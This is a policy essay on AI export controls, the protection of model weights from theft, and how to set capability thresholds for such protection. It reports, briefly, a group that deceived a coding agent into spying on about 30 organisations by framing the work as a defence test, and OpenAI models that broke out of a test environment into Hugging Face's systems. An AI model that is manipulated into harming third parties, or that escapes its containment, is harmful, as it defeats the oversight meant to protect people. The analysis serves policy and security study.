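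Rozenshtein suggests instead that an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might itself be controlled technology, and such an answer clearly does reach the customer. That would be a good reason to require Anthropic to block such answers, which Fable's classifiers were meant to do. It would justify cutting off every foreign user only if the classifiers did not work, and whether they worked was in dispute.

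Congress had apparently assumed that the department lacked this power, because the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January 2026, would have been unnecessary if export law already covered remote use. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company also planned to seek an injunction. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left little for an injunction to stop.

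Whatever its legal basis, the order was easy to enforce because the models ran only on servers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 within hours, whereas the United States spent two years negotiating to get IBM's computers out of a Russian weapons laboratory. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software usually lacks. Anthropic's servers provided one, but an order of this kind could not have recalled an open-weight model.

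### Naming a product instead of setting a limit

Unlike the computer rules, the June order had no numerical threshold or list of countries, because it was based on a judgement about one company's product.

Naming models made the control precise. CTP, APP and training compute are all indirect measures, and each ranks some products wrongly. The government could in principle look at finished models and act on what they did, and its decision didn't affect any other model, including Anthropic's older ones. It also acted within three days of the release. A decision about a single product doesn't become outdated the way a threshold does, because officials can withdraw it when the facts change.

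The June order was far less precise about customers than the country tiers of 1996, which let a manufacturer sell any computer to a civilian buyer in Western Europe or Japan without a licence. The order treated a British hospital and a Russian intelligence agency alike until the second letter exempted approved organisations one by one.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and with no contractual remedy. They advise other countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open-weight models as a hedge. Sun Microsystems had similarly complained that licensing delays made American suppliers look unreliable, but its customers kept the computers they had already bought.

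The department also published no assessment of foreign availability. On Anthropic's evidence, an assessment would have found that Fable 5's abilities were available abroad, at least those in Amazon's report, because a Chinese model had them too. It would probably have found no foreign equivalent to Mythos 5, since Anthropic itself said that no other model could match it. A formal assessment might therefore have led the department to treat the two models differently, whereas the first letter treated them identically. The four members of Congress asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability and whether the department had applied the same standard to all of them.

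Other developers could learn very little from the order. Under MTOPS, a company could calculate a computer's rating before building it, but in June 2026 a company about to release a powerful model had no way to know which test result would lead to a letter, or how to get the letter withdrawn. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

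There was no published standard, so the two sides had to bargain. Anthropic offered the government early access to future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research. These may well be good ideas, but a company whose main products are switched off indefinitely is in a poor position to refuse.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a clear and fair process set out in law. It has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how much more they let an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak scores low on the first if weaker public models can already do the same, which is much like a test of foreign availability. But the scale is voluntary, and Anthropic is drafting it with other companies whose products it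 would be used to judge.

### After the order

No general American rule on exporting AI models or their weights seems to have followed by December 2026. Mayer Brown had suggested that BIS could publish the technical features that worried it in a part of the control list reserved for new technologies, so that every developer would know whether the controls applied to its models. BIS has apparently not done so.

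The government removed the only general control on model weights it had written. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule on the remote use of AI chips, released on 16 November and due to take effect three days later. The new rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion rule, which BIS had never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rescission deleted the entry for model weights from the control list.

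The November rule again uses a published number and named groups of countries. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. That is roughly the computing power of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS adds up the computing of data centres that share work, so a customer can't stay below the limit by splitting a job between them.

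The rule also affects models indirectly. Holland & Knight explain that the limit can cover computing sold to a company outside China if that company uses it to train models for a Chinese firm or supplies models to one. If a developer in Singapore rents many chips and sells a Chinese firm access to its model, the data centre's chip supplier could therefore face a licensing problem, even though the model itself needs no licence.

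This control and the June order depend on similar legal claims that providing something remotely can fall under export law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised the opposite about computing capacity, and that the Remote Access Security Act has not become law. The rule also gives BIS a new power to send "is informed" letters about chips. For models, Lutnick still has the powers he cited in June, and developers have no published standard for when he might use them again.

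## Does the computer precedent apply to protecting AI models from theft?

The June 2026 order restricted whom Anthropic could supply. A duty to protect model weights from theft is a different kind of rule, but its supporters still have to explain why it would fare better than the MTOPS limits did.

### The case that it applies

The MTOPS limits stopped working because the computers they restricted became widely available, and the same is happening with AI models. Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of performance, and some publish their models' weights. Once a comparable model is free to download, protecting a company's own model from theft does little beyond protecting its revenue.

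Rivals also build their own technology, as India and China did with supercomputers, and Lewis expects the same with AI chips. Lind and Mastanduno think China is a much harder target than the Soviet Union was, because Chinese companies can use and improve the technology they obtain. Huawei, for instance, responded to American restrictions by developing its own operating system. For a country with that ability, stealing a model may only save the time needed to develop one.

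In the 1990s, US security agencies could not find a level of computing power at which the danger began, and a threshold for AI models has the same weakness. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) reject the idea that training compute measures what a model can do. They also argue that the debate has focused on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction and neglected surveillance and targeting, for which militaries already use AI. A government has to know which harm it is trying to prevent before it can judge how much security is enough.

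The burden of strict security would fall on the few companies responsible for the American lead. The MTOPS limits cost manufacturers some sales, but strict security rules could slow research itself, and foreign competitors would not have to follow them. A duty written for two or three models could also spread to dozens. Lind and Mastanduno found that CoCom's restrictions expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged supplier countries to defect.

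### The case that it does not

The main reply is that AI companies don't have to sell model weights. Computer manufacturers had to hand over their machines to make money, but the few companies with leading closed models sell the models' outputs, so they can guard the weights without losing sales.

| | Computers under the MTOPS limits | Weights of a closed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who has them | Many manufacturers, resellers and buyers | The developer and a few business partners |
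| What a customer usually gets | The computer | Answers |
| What the rule costs the company | Some sales | Money, research speed and perhaps some sales |
| What one leak gives a rival | One computer | As many copies as it has chips to run |
| Whether anyone can undo a leak | Sometimes | Almost never |

Some customers do hold copies of a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, draws partly on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It lists five settings in which developers have to protect weights, including one where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. A strict duty to protect weights might end that business, though most customers don't need a copy.

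The United States got its computer back from Changsha and had others moved out of the weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16. But getting a stolen model file back achieves nothing if the thief has kept another copy or published it. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing reports about language models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

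This makes weights more worth guarding than a single computer, but also harder to guard. An export control that failed for 5% of computers would still block the other 95%, whereas a spy agency needs to steal a file only once. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Would a rival catch up anyway?

The value of stolen weights depends largely on how long the thief would have needed to match them. British and American government testers published the best recent evidence on this in July 2026, from a test of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

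In one part of the test, the models tried to exploit 41 recent weaknesses in V8, a component of Google's Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is that the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this for none of the 41, while the most capable closed models achieved it for about 20 on average. In another part, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

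The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them. A thief could also remove the safeguards, so this is the right comparison for theft. An attacker targeting a badly defended company can already download a model that sometimes succeeds, but one targeting a well-defended browser would still gain a lot by stealing a closed model.

AI models are improving quickly enough that a lead of a few months can matter. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one eighteen months earlier. If progress was steady, a model six months newer would have completed about 1.8 times as many steps.

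A rival that steals one model gains the months it would have needed to match it. Repeated theft would be worse, because a rival that steals every new model never falls behind. It also avoids much of the cost of training, which RAND gives as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of developing the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

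The prospect that others will build equally capable models is therefore a reason to stop guarding old models, but a fairly weak reason to leave the newest one unprotected.

### How much computing would a thief need?

Soviet factories often struggled to use the Western equipment they obtained. A stolen model should be much easier to use, because training is finished and the model runs on standard chips. RAND writes that the thief would need only enough computing power to run it and a description of its architecture (how its parts fit together). A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

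A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold one copy, and a few more would provide the extra memory needed to run it. Training such a model might take 100,000 H100s about a month. A thief could therefore run a stolen copy on far fewer chips than were needed to train it, and far fewer than the roughly 760 H100s at which the November 2026 rule on remote computing starts to apply.

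In 2024 RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so a million dollars would buy more than 200 billion tokens. Newer models often use more tokens per task, but the cost of a single attack is still low. In the British tests, a full attempt on the simulated network cost about £65, so a spy agency could make a thousand attempts for about £65,000.

Chip controls would still limit how widely a country could use a stolen model, but they would do much less to stop it from using the model for a few hacking operations.

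*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. A seller would apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Officials would use inspections and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still in their data centres. A chip could also estimate its location from the delay in signals to known landmarks, and switch itself off in the wrong country.

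These checks would have helped in the 1990s, when American inspectors struggled to locate exported computers. They would make it harder to smuggle the thousands of chips needed for training. But the comparison with uranium is weaker for stolen weights. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the amount of computing largely determines what an AI developer can achieve, much as the amount of nuclear material influences a bomb's yield. A thief starts with a finished model and does not need the computing to train one, and no realistic inspection system could account for every group of 30 chips in the world.

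### Can paid access replace theft?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that restricting the transfer of weights is futile because an attacker can learn what it needs by querying a commercially available model. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model also includes distillation and a related method, model extraction.

The model answers an imitator needs are cheap to produce. At RAND's 2024 figure for running costs, a billion tokens of them would cost about $5,000, though a customer would pay more. RAND suggests limiting how many questions each account may ask, but an imitator can open many accounts, just as a buyer in 2000 could link many small computers.

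Imitation still gives the attacker less than theft does. The imitator has to train its own model and can learn only from what appears in the original's answers. If the original's safeguards block answers about weapons, the imitator won't get those answers, whereas someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

One case shows how much an attacker can do with access to a model alone. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it said was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group deceived the model by presenting the operation as a test of defences, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The group broke into a few of its targets without stealing any weights.

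The case supports Khlaaf and colleagues up to a point, because securing the model file did not stop the group from using the model. But Anthropic detected the campaign because the model was running on a service the company could monitor. If the group had run a stolen copy on its own chips, Anthropic could not have monitored its use or closed its account.

### What does protection against a state require?

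RAND sorts attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and defines a security level (SL) that should be enough to stop each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---:|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords, software updates, basic training | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres | not specified |
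| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Limits built into hardware on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort by an attacker they are meant to withstand. SL4 should stop operations that a top state can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations that such a state cares about most, and a leading AI model could well be the target of one.

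The large size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. Suppose the hardware limits the servers holding a two-terabyte model to sending out one megabyte a second, which is enough for about 200,000 tokens of English text. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 23 days to copy the weights, and customers would get no answers in the meantime. A thief who used only 1% of the connection to avoid attention would need more than six years, and by then the model would be worthless.

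RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate use. The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while a processor is using them. In mid-2024 RAND judged it promising but not yet ready for commercial use.

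RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. One reason is that a commercial model has to stay online, and RAND thought standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 plan therefore isolates the weights completely except when a model is serving customers. The plan also recommends developing hardware that lets customers use a model without ever releasing the weights.

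This weakens the claim that developers can guard the weights without losing sales. The claim seems right for SL3 and probably for SL4, but a developer that wants SL5 may have to keep the model off the market until somebody builds the new hardware.

Some of the experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has shown that a system built to SL5 would withstand an attack by one of those states.

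### How well do developers meet it?

No leading developer appears to be close to SL5. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading developers are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some may have started SL4. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3. In 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted a standard meant to stop most attackers, but not state programmes that specifically target the company.

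The first two are outsiders' estimates, since developers have good reason not to publish details of their defences. The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

Work on SL5 was still at an early stage in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first version of a standard for AI data centres, was published that May, nearly two years after RAND's report. Even this standard describes SL5 only as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most serious operations.

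An incident that July showed how difficult isolation can be. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had believed the environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the models properly. Nobody reported a theft of OpenAI's weights, but one of the most advanced developers had failed to achieve the isolation that SL5 depends on.

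### What does strict security cost?

RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience much more than the lower levels do. Its experts disagreed particularly about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software could reduce the conflict between security and productivity, because most employees need to use a model but very few need to copy it.

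Protecting research ideas would be more disruptive. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's five levels to the methods that make AI models better or cheaper to train. A company can restrict access to a file, but these ideas are also in documents, messages and its researchers' heads, and an employee can reveal one in conversation at a conference.

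At the fourth level, their plan includes strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and checks on staff as they leave work. The fifth level adds security clearances, on-site living quarters, and a ban on remote work. It also forbids anyone from working on more than one of the most sensitive groups of ideas, although researchers in the field often have to combine them. The experts they consulted mostly accepted that such measures were costly and that strong security was needed, but disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs.

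A company does not have to protect its model weights and its ideas equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that it might reasonably choose the fourth security level for weights and the second for ideas. A rival who stole the ideas would still need chips, data and time to train a model, so protecting the weights would still have some value.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting models from theft by a superpower would do more harm than good. They write that at most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send talent abroad, and the remaining researchers would have to move to an isolated site. They recommend enough security to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, roughly RAND's SL3.

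Another of their reasons depends on their theory of deterrence. They expect powerful states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give a rival a decisive advantage, and think this mutual threat could keep the peace. In their view, trying to shut out other states completely could provoke an attack. Someone who doubts this theory can still accept their point about staff, but has less reason to tolerate theft by a state.

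They also consider publication worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use a published model to make biological weapons. That seems right, since a government that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret. But the theft creates another copy that the developer cannot protect, and someone could steal or leak it.

Security can slow a company's research enough to cancel its benefit. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of a foreign rival, and both progress at the same speed. If the rival steals each model on release, the lead gives the company no advantage. If security stops the thefts but slows the company's research by 10%, the company loses 1.2 months of its lead each year and is still two months ahead after five years. If security slows research by 25%, the lead is gone in less than three years. In both cases the security helps for a time,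 but only because the thefts were otherwise certain. If thefts were rare, the company might do better without it.

### What should the delay be used for?

Many people take the middle view that controls can delay a determined rival's access to a technology but cannot prevent it forever. Lind and Mastanduno accept that CoCom's controls probably had some effect, but stress that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military opponent for four decades while its technology lagged. Since a lead of some years did not remove that threat, a lead of some months in AI is even less likely to remove one.

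A delay is therefore worthwhile mainly if someone uses it to make the eventual loss of control less harmful. Writing about terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but say it gives governments time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment against a biological attack. Progress on both is measurable, and the protection lasts after the model has spread.

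The benefit of a delay is less clear against another superpower, which will probably have a comparable model before long. The delay could allow time for diplomacy. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could work out ways to inspect each other's AI projects, which would reduce the risk of sabotage. A delay that only preserves a lead is worth less because the company has to keep paying for it, as in the example above.

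The American government never settled this question for computers. It had no proper study of how rivals would use fast machines, so it could not judge well whether another year of delay was worth the trouble.

Protecting models from theft has a clearer purpose in cybersecurity. Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. If trusted defenders get such a model first, they can fix the weaknesses it finds before a thief or a rival can exploit them.

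But repairs help only if people install them. RAND reports that between 2015 and 2018, criminals using the SamSam ransomware attacked systems through weaknesses identified in 2010 to 2012. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI models already find weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. A six-month delay could be very useful to a software company that issues a repair within weeks, but it would do little for a hospital that takes three years to install it.

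## How could a threshold for protecting AI models be set and revised?

A law that requires developers to protect their models has to specify which models it covers. The Stanford studies placed the limit for computers between a lower and an upper bound, and the same method works for AI models with small changes.

The threshold's lower bound is the capability of the best open-weight model, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download for free. The upper bound is the lowest capability that would let a thief cause the harm or gain the advantage the government fears. Strict security is worth requiring only while the upper bound is above the lower one. Officials could track a new computer for perhaps two years, but they cannot control an open-weight model from the day it is released.

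### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed ones. A separate estimate from the same institute has the top score rising by about 14 points a year, which would put the lower bound about five points behind the best model:

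14 × 4/12 ≈ 4.7 points

But the gap Epoch measured directly was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The difference probably comes mostly from how Epoch counted the months. It treated an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed model unless the closed model was better by more than the uncertainty in the scores could explain. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months, or about 7 points. The 8-point figure is more useful for setting a threshold, since a regulator has to compare the models that exist on a given day.

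In April 2026, for example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, so a thief would still have gained something by stealing it. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model of the previous summer, scored 150.0, so a thief could have downloaded Kimi K2.6 instead and had a model as good.

These scores are uncertain, however. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes Opus 4.7's score. A regulator could be fairly confident that the best closed models were ahead, but much less confident about which side of a threshold a particular model was on.

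The gap also changes. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated it at three months and 7 points. The true gap may be larger than either estimate, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and developers don't always release their best models. An unreleased model may be the one a spy agency most wants to steal.

### What the average hides

A general index can be a poor guide to a particular danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a whole network, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence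 because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its internal tests in 2025 found a lag of six to ten months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not necessarily mean that open models have fallen further behind.

An average lag is also unreliable after a sudden advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures don't predict whether future open-weight models will match them. Three months later, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how well models turn software weaknesses into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder.

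The choice of test can even reverse the ranking of models. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, which scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym but lower than both on ExploitBench. CyberGym tests how well a model finds known weaknesses. An official who looked only at that test could conclude that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were no longer worth protecting from theft. ExploitBench seems the better guide, because an attacker needs a working attack and not just a list of weaknesses.

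Cost also matters because it limits how many attempts an attacker can make. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus. If the DeepSeek model occasionally succeeds, the lower bound is higher than its average score suggests, but more attempts don't help if it always gets stuck at the same step.

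Officials therefore need a separate lower bound for each danger they want to prevent, measured with a test that resembles the harm.

### A fixed danger and a moving lead

Governments have two quite different reasons to protect a model from theft, and each needs its own threshold.

One reason to protect a model is that it poses a specific danger, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The capability that makes a model dangerous in this way stays roughly the same when somebody releases a better model, so the threshold should stay where it is until open-weight models reach it.

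The other reason to protect a model is to keep a broad economic or military lead. A model that puts its owner a year ahead today may be ordinary in two years, so a threshold for protecting that lead has to rise as the best models improve.

An example shows how the two thresholds apply to the same model. Suppose the best closed model scores 159 on Epoch's index, the best open-weight model scores 151, and both scores rise by 14 points a year. Suppose also that a serious danger begins at 158, although a real threshold would use a test of the danger itself. Finally, suppose a rival has nothing better than the open-weight model, and officials think strict security is worthwhile if a theft would save the rival at least three months, or 3.5 points of progress.

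| Months later | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Danger threshold | Lead threshold | Reason to protect the original model, at 159 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 159.0 | 151.0 | 158 | 154.5 | Danger and lead |
| 3 | 162.5 | 154.5 | 158 | 158.0 | Danger and lead |
| 5 | 164.8 | 156.8 | 158 | 160.3 | Danger only |
| 7 | 167.2 | 159.2 | No longer useful | 162.7 | None |

After five months, the original model is no longer the best, and stealing it would save a rival less than three months. But it is as dangerous as when its developer finished it, and nobody can yet download an equivalent. A rule that protected only the best models would have stopped protecting it too early.

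The disagreement could last much longer than in the example. If open-weight developers fail to match a sudden advance, or stop publishing their best models, an old model could remain dangerous for years after it stops being valuable to a competitor. Woodward and Rogoyski note that China, whose companies now publish many of the best open-weight models, could restrict those companies' future models.

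But protecting an old model may be fairly cheap. RAND's highest security level is hard to reach largely because a commercial model has to stay online. Once customers have moved to a newer model, the developer can store the old weights on a machine with no network connection, or delete them. Protection costs more if customers still depend on the old model.

Once an open-weight model reaches the danger threshold, guarding closed models no longer prevents that danger. This seems to have happened with one kind of cyberattack. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the weakness. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Better security at Anthropic or OpenAI would not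 stop anyone from doing this, but getting updates to users faster would help.

The capability a model needs to pose a given danger can change somewhat. Vaccines or more secure software may raise the capability an attacker needs, and better tools for using a model may lower the capability the model itself needs. Either change would be a security reason to move the threshold. The increases in the MTOPS threshold for supercomputer exports mostly lacked such a reason.

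The lead threshold has a different weakness. There is always a best model, so a rule that protects the leading model could stay in force forever without anyone showing that a theft would do much harm. Officials should have to explain what they expect a few months' lead to achieve.

### Ways of revising a threshold

A threshold could be reviewed on fixed dates, as the Clinton administration promised to do every six months with its computer limits. But in six months, the best AI models gain about 7 points on Epoch's index, which is nearly the gap between open and closed models in early 2026. If a waiting period followed each review, as under the 1997 act, the new threshold could easily be out of date by the time it took effect.

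*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control. That is sensible, but a schedule only ensures that officials look at the threshold. By 2000 the MTOPS reviews were frequent enough, but officials mainly asked about the market and seldom about military uses. A review every six months would be enough to study the dangers, which change fairly slowly, if officials also tested each important open-weight model when it was released.

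A threshold could be tied to the best open-weight model. The AI Diffusion rule would have done this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. A threshold set this way needs no review date. Officials can also download and test an open-weight model, which gives them better evidence than the manufacturers' forecasts used to justify raising the MTOPS thresholds.

But a link to open-weight models can show only that protection has become pointless, because it tracks what is available. It can't show whether a model above the threshold is dangerous in the first place. Results also depend on the test, and developers can train an open-weight model to do well on public benchmarks. The link would then end protection for closed models that were actually much better. A safer version would remove protection against one danger at a time, and only after an open-weight model had matched the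 closed one on a private government test.

A threshold could expire unless it is renewed. The 1997 act still required a limit in MTOPS after most officials had lost faith in that metric, and Congress failed to repeal the requirement. If the limit had expired after two years, someone would have had to justify renewing it.

However, letting limits expire has a serious flaw, because officials may not do the necessary studies first. By 2002, the National Defense Authorization Act of 2000 and an older Defense Department directive called for regular studies of how exported technology affected national security, including a yearly review of computers sold to China. GAO found that the department had not completed them. If the limits had expired without those studies, the computers would have been freed from control because the department had failed to act.

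Whether a duty to protect AI models expires by default should probably depend on the reason for it. A duty meant to preserve a broad lead costs money and slows research every year, so it can reasonably end unless officials renew it. A duty that guards against a specific danger should continue until officials show that the danger has passed or that an equivalent model is freely available, because nobody can recall stolen weights.

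A threshold could be based on capability tests instead of training compute, which can be a poor guide to how capable a model is. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 86 times the roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴ used for the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Yet Kimi K2.5 has a slightly higher capability score, 148.2 compared with 147.4 for Grok 4. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover Grok 4 but miss both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, which scores 150.0 and used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵. Epoch labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but they would have to be very wrong for Grok 4 to have used less compute than Kimi K2.5.

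A compute threshold meant to guard against a fixed danger also has to keep falling as training methods improve. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the level at which a rule stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They expect that inspectors enforcing an international agreement would eventually be unable to find the small facilities capable of breaking it. A national security duty would face a milder version of this problem, since a low enough threshold would cover many small companies that could never afford protection against a foreign spy agency.

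Testing capability directly avoids both problems but creates others. Testers can miss what a model can do. AISI thinks its setup probably slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not try to get the best possible performance from them. A developer that wants to avoid strict security also has a reason to want low scores, much as computer exporters had a reason to want low ratings.

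The greatest difficulty is timing, because a thief can steal weights before anybody has tested the finished model. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance, so a rule could require strong security from the start of a large run. Test results could then determine whether the developer must keep that security in place. A developer training a smaller model would need to run tests during training and strengthen its security if the results were alarming.

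**Case-by-case decisions.** The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered one company's models and came within three days of their release. Such decisions are too late to protect models against theft. A company can switch off a service in ninety minutes, but rebuilding a data centre or vetting staff takes much longer, so developers need to know well in advance what standard they will have to meet.

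Officials could still make exceptions for individual models. They could cover a small model that is unusually dangerous, or exempt a large one that tests show to be harmless, provided they give reasons that other developers can use.

### Who should set the threshold?

Developers know most about their models, but they also pay to secure them. A company just above a proposed threshold will want a higher one. A company that already has strong security might prefer strict rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford. Either may be right, but neither should supply most of the evidence for the threshold. Most of the evidence for the last MTOPS increase came from the computer industry.

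Agencies have interests too. Officials responsible for security will tend to set a threshold that covers too many models, because they will get the blame if a spy steals a model, while few people will notice research that strict security prevented. Officials who want American companies to sell more abroad may set one that covers too few. An agency could also use the threat of strict rules to win concessions from a developer.

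One remedy is to separate measuring from deciding. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 people in Silicon Valley were praising GLM-5.2 for matching models such as Claude Opus 4.8 on long tasks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2's cyber abilities and found them weaker than those of Opus 4.8, though probably the best of any open-weight model at its release. Both judgements may be correct, but CAISI's is far more useful for deciding whether a closed model's hacking abilities still need protection.

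CAISI belongs to the department that restricted Anthropic's models, so it isn't fully independent of the people who decide. Its joint test of Kimi K3 with AISI is somewhat reassuring because a second government took part. Testers also need to look at both bounds, by checking whether a model is dangerous and whether an equivalent is already freely available. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, which reportedly does not cover open ones. Reviews that leave out open models can do only the first check.

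A minister or department head who answers to the legislature should decide how much risk is acceptable and how much slowing of research to accept in exchange for a few months of delay, because these are political judgements that cannot be settled by tests. The intelligence agencies would need to advise on which groups could use a stolen model, a question that officials never properly answered when they controlled computer exports.

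An outside auditor could check the work, but GAO's experience suggests that criticism alone is too weak. In 2002 the National Security Council, which coordinated computer policy among the departments, declined to discuss the President's report with GAO. The State Department defended the increase by saying that buyers could link smaller computers. But a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had concluded that linked computers were not equivalent to a single large one. GAO identified this contradiction only after the new limit had taken effect.

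It suggested that Congress consider making the government complete the legally required assessments before changing the limit again. A law on AI security could include that condition from the start, at least for thresholds based on a specific danger. Officials could keep the details of weapons tests secret and still publish which danger they had assessed, how the best open-weight model had performed, and why they had moved the threshold.
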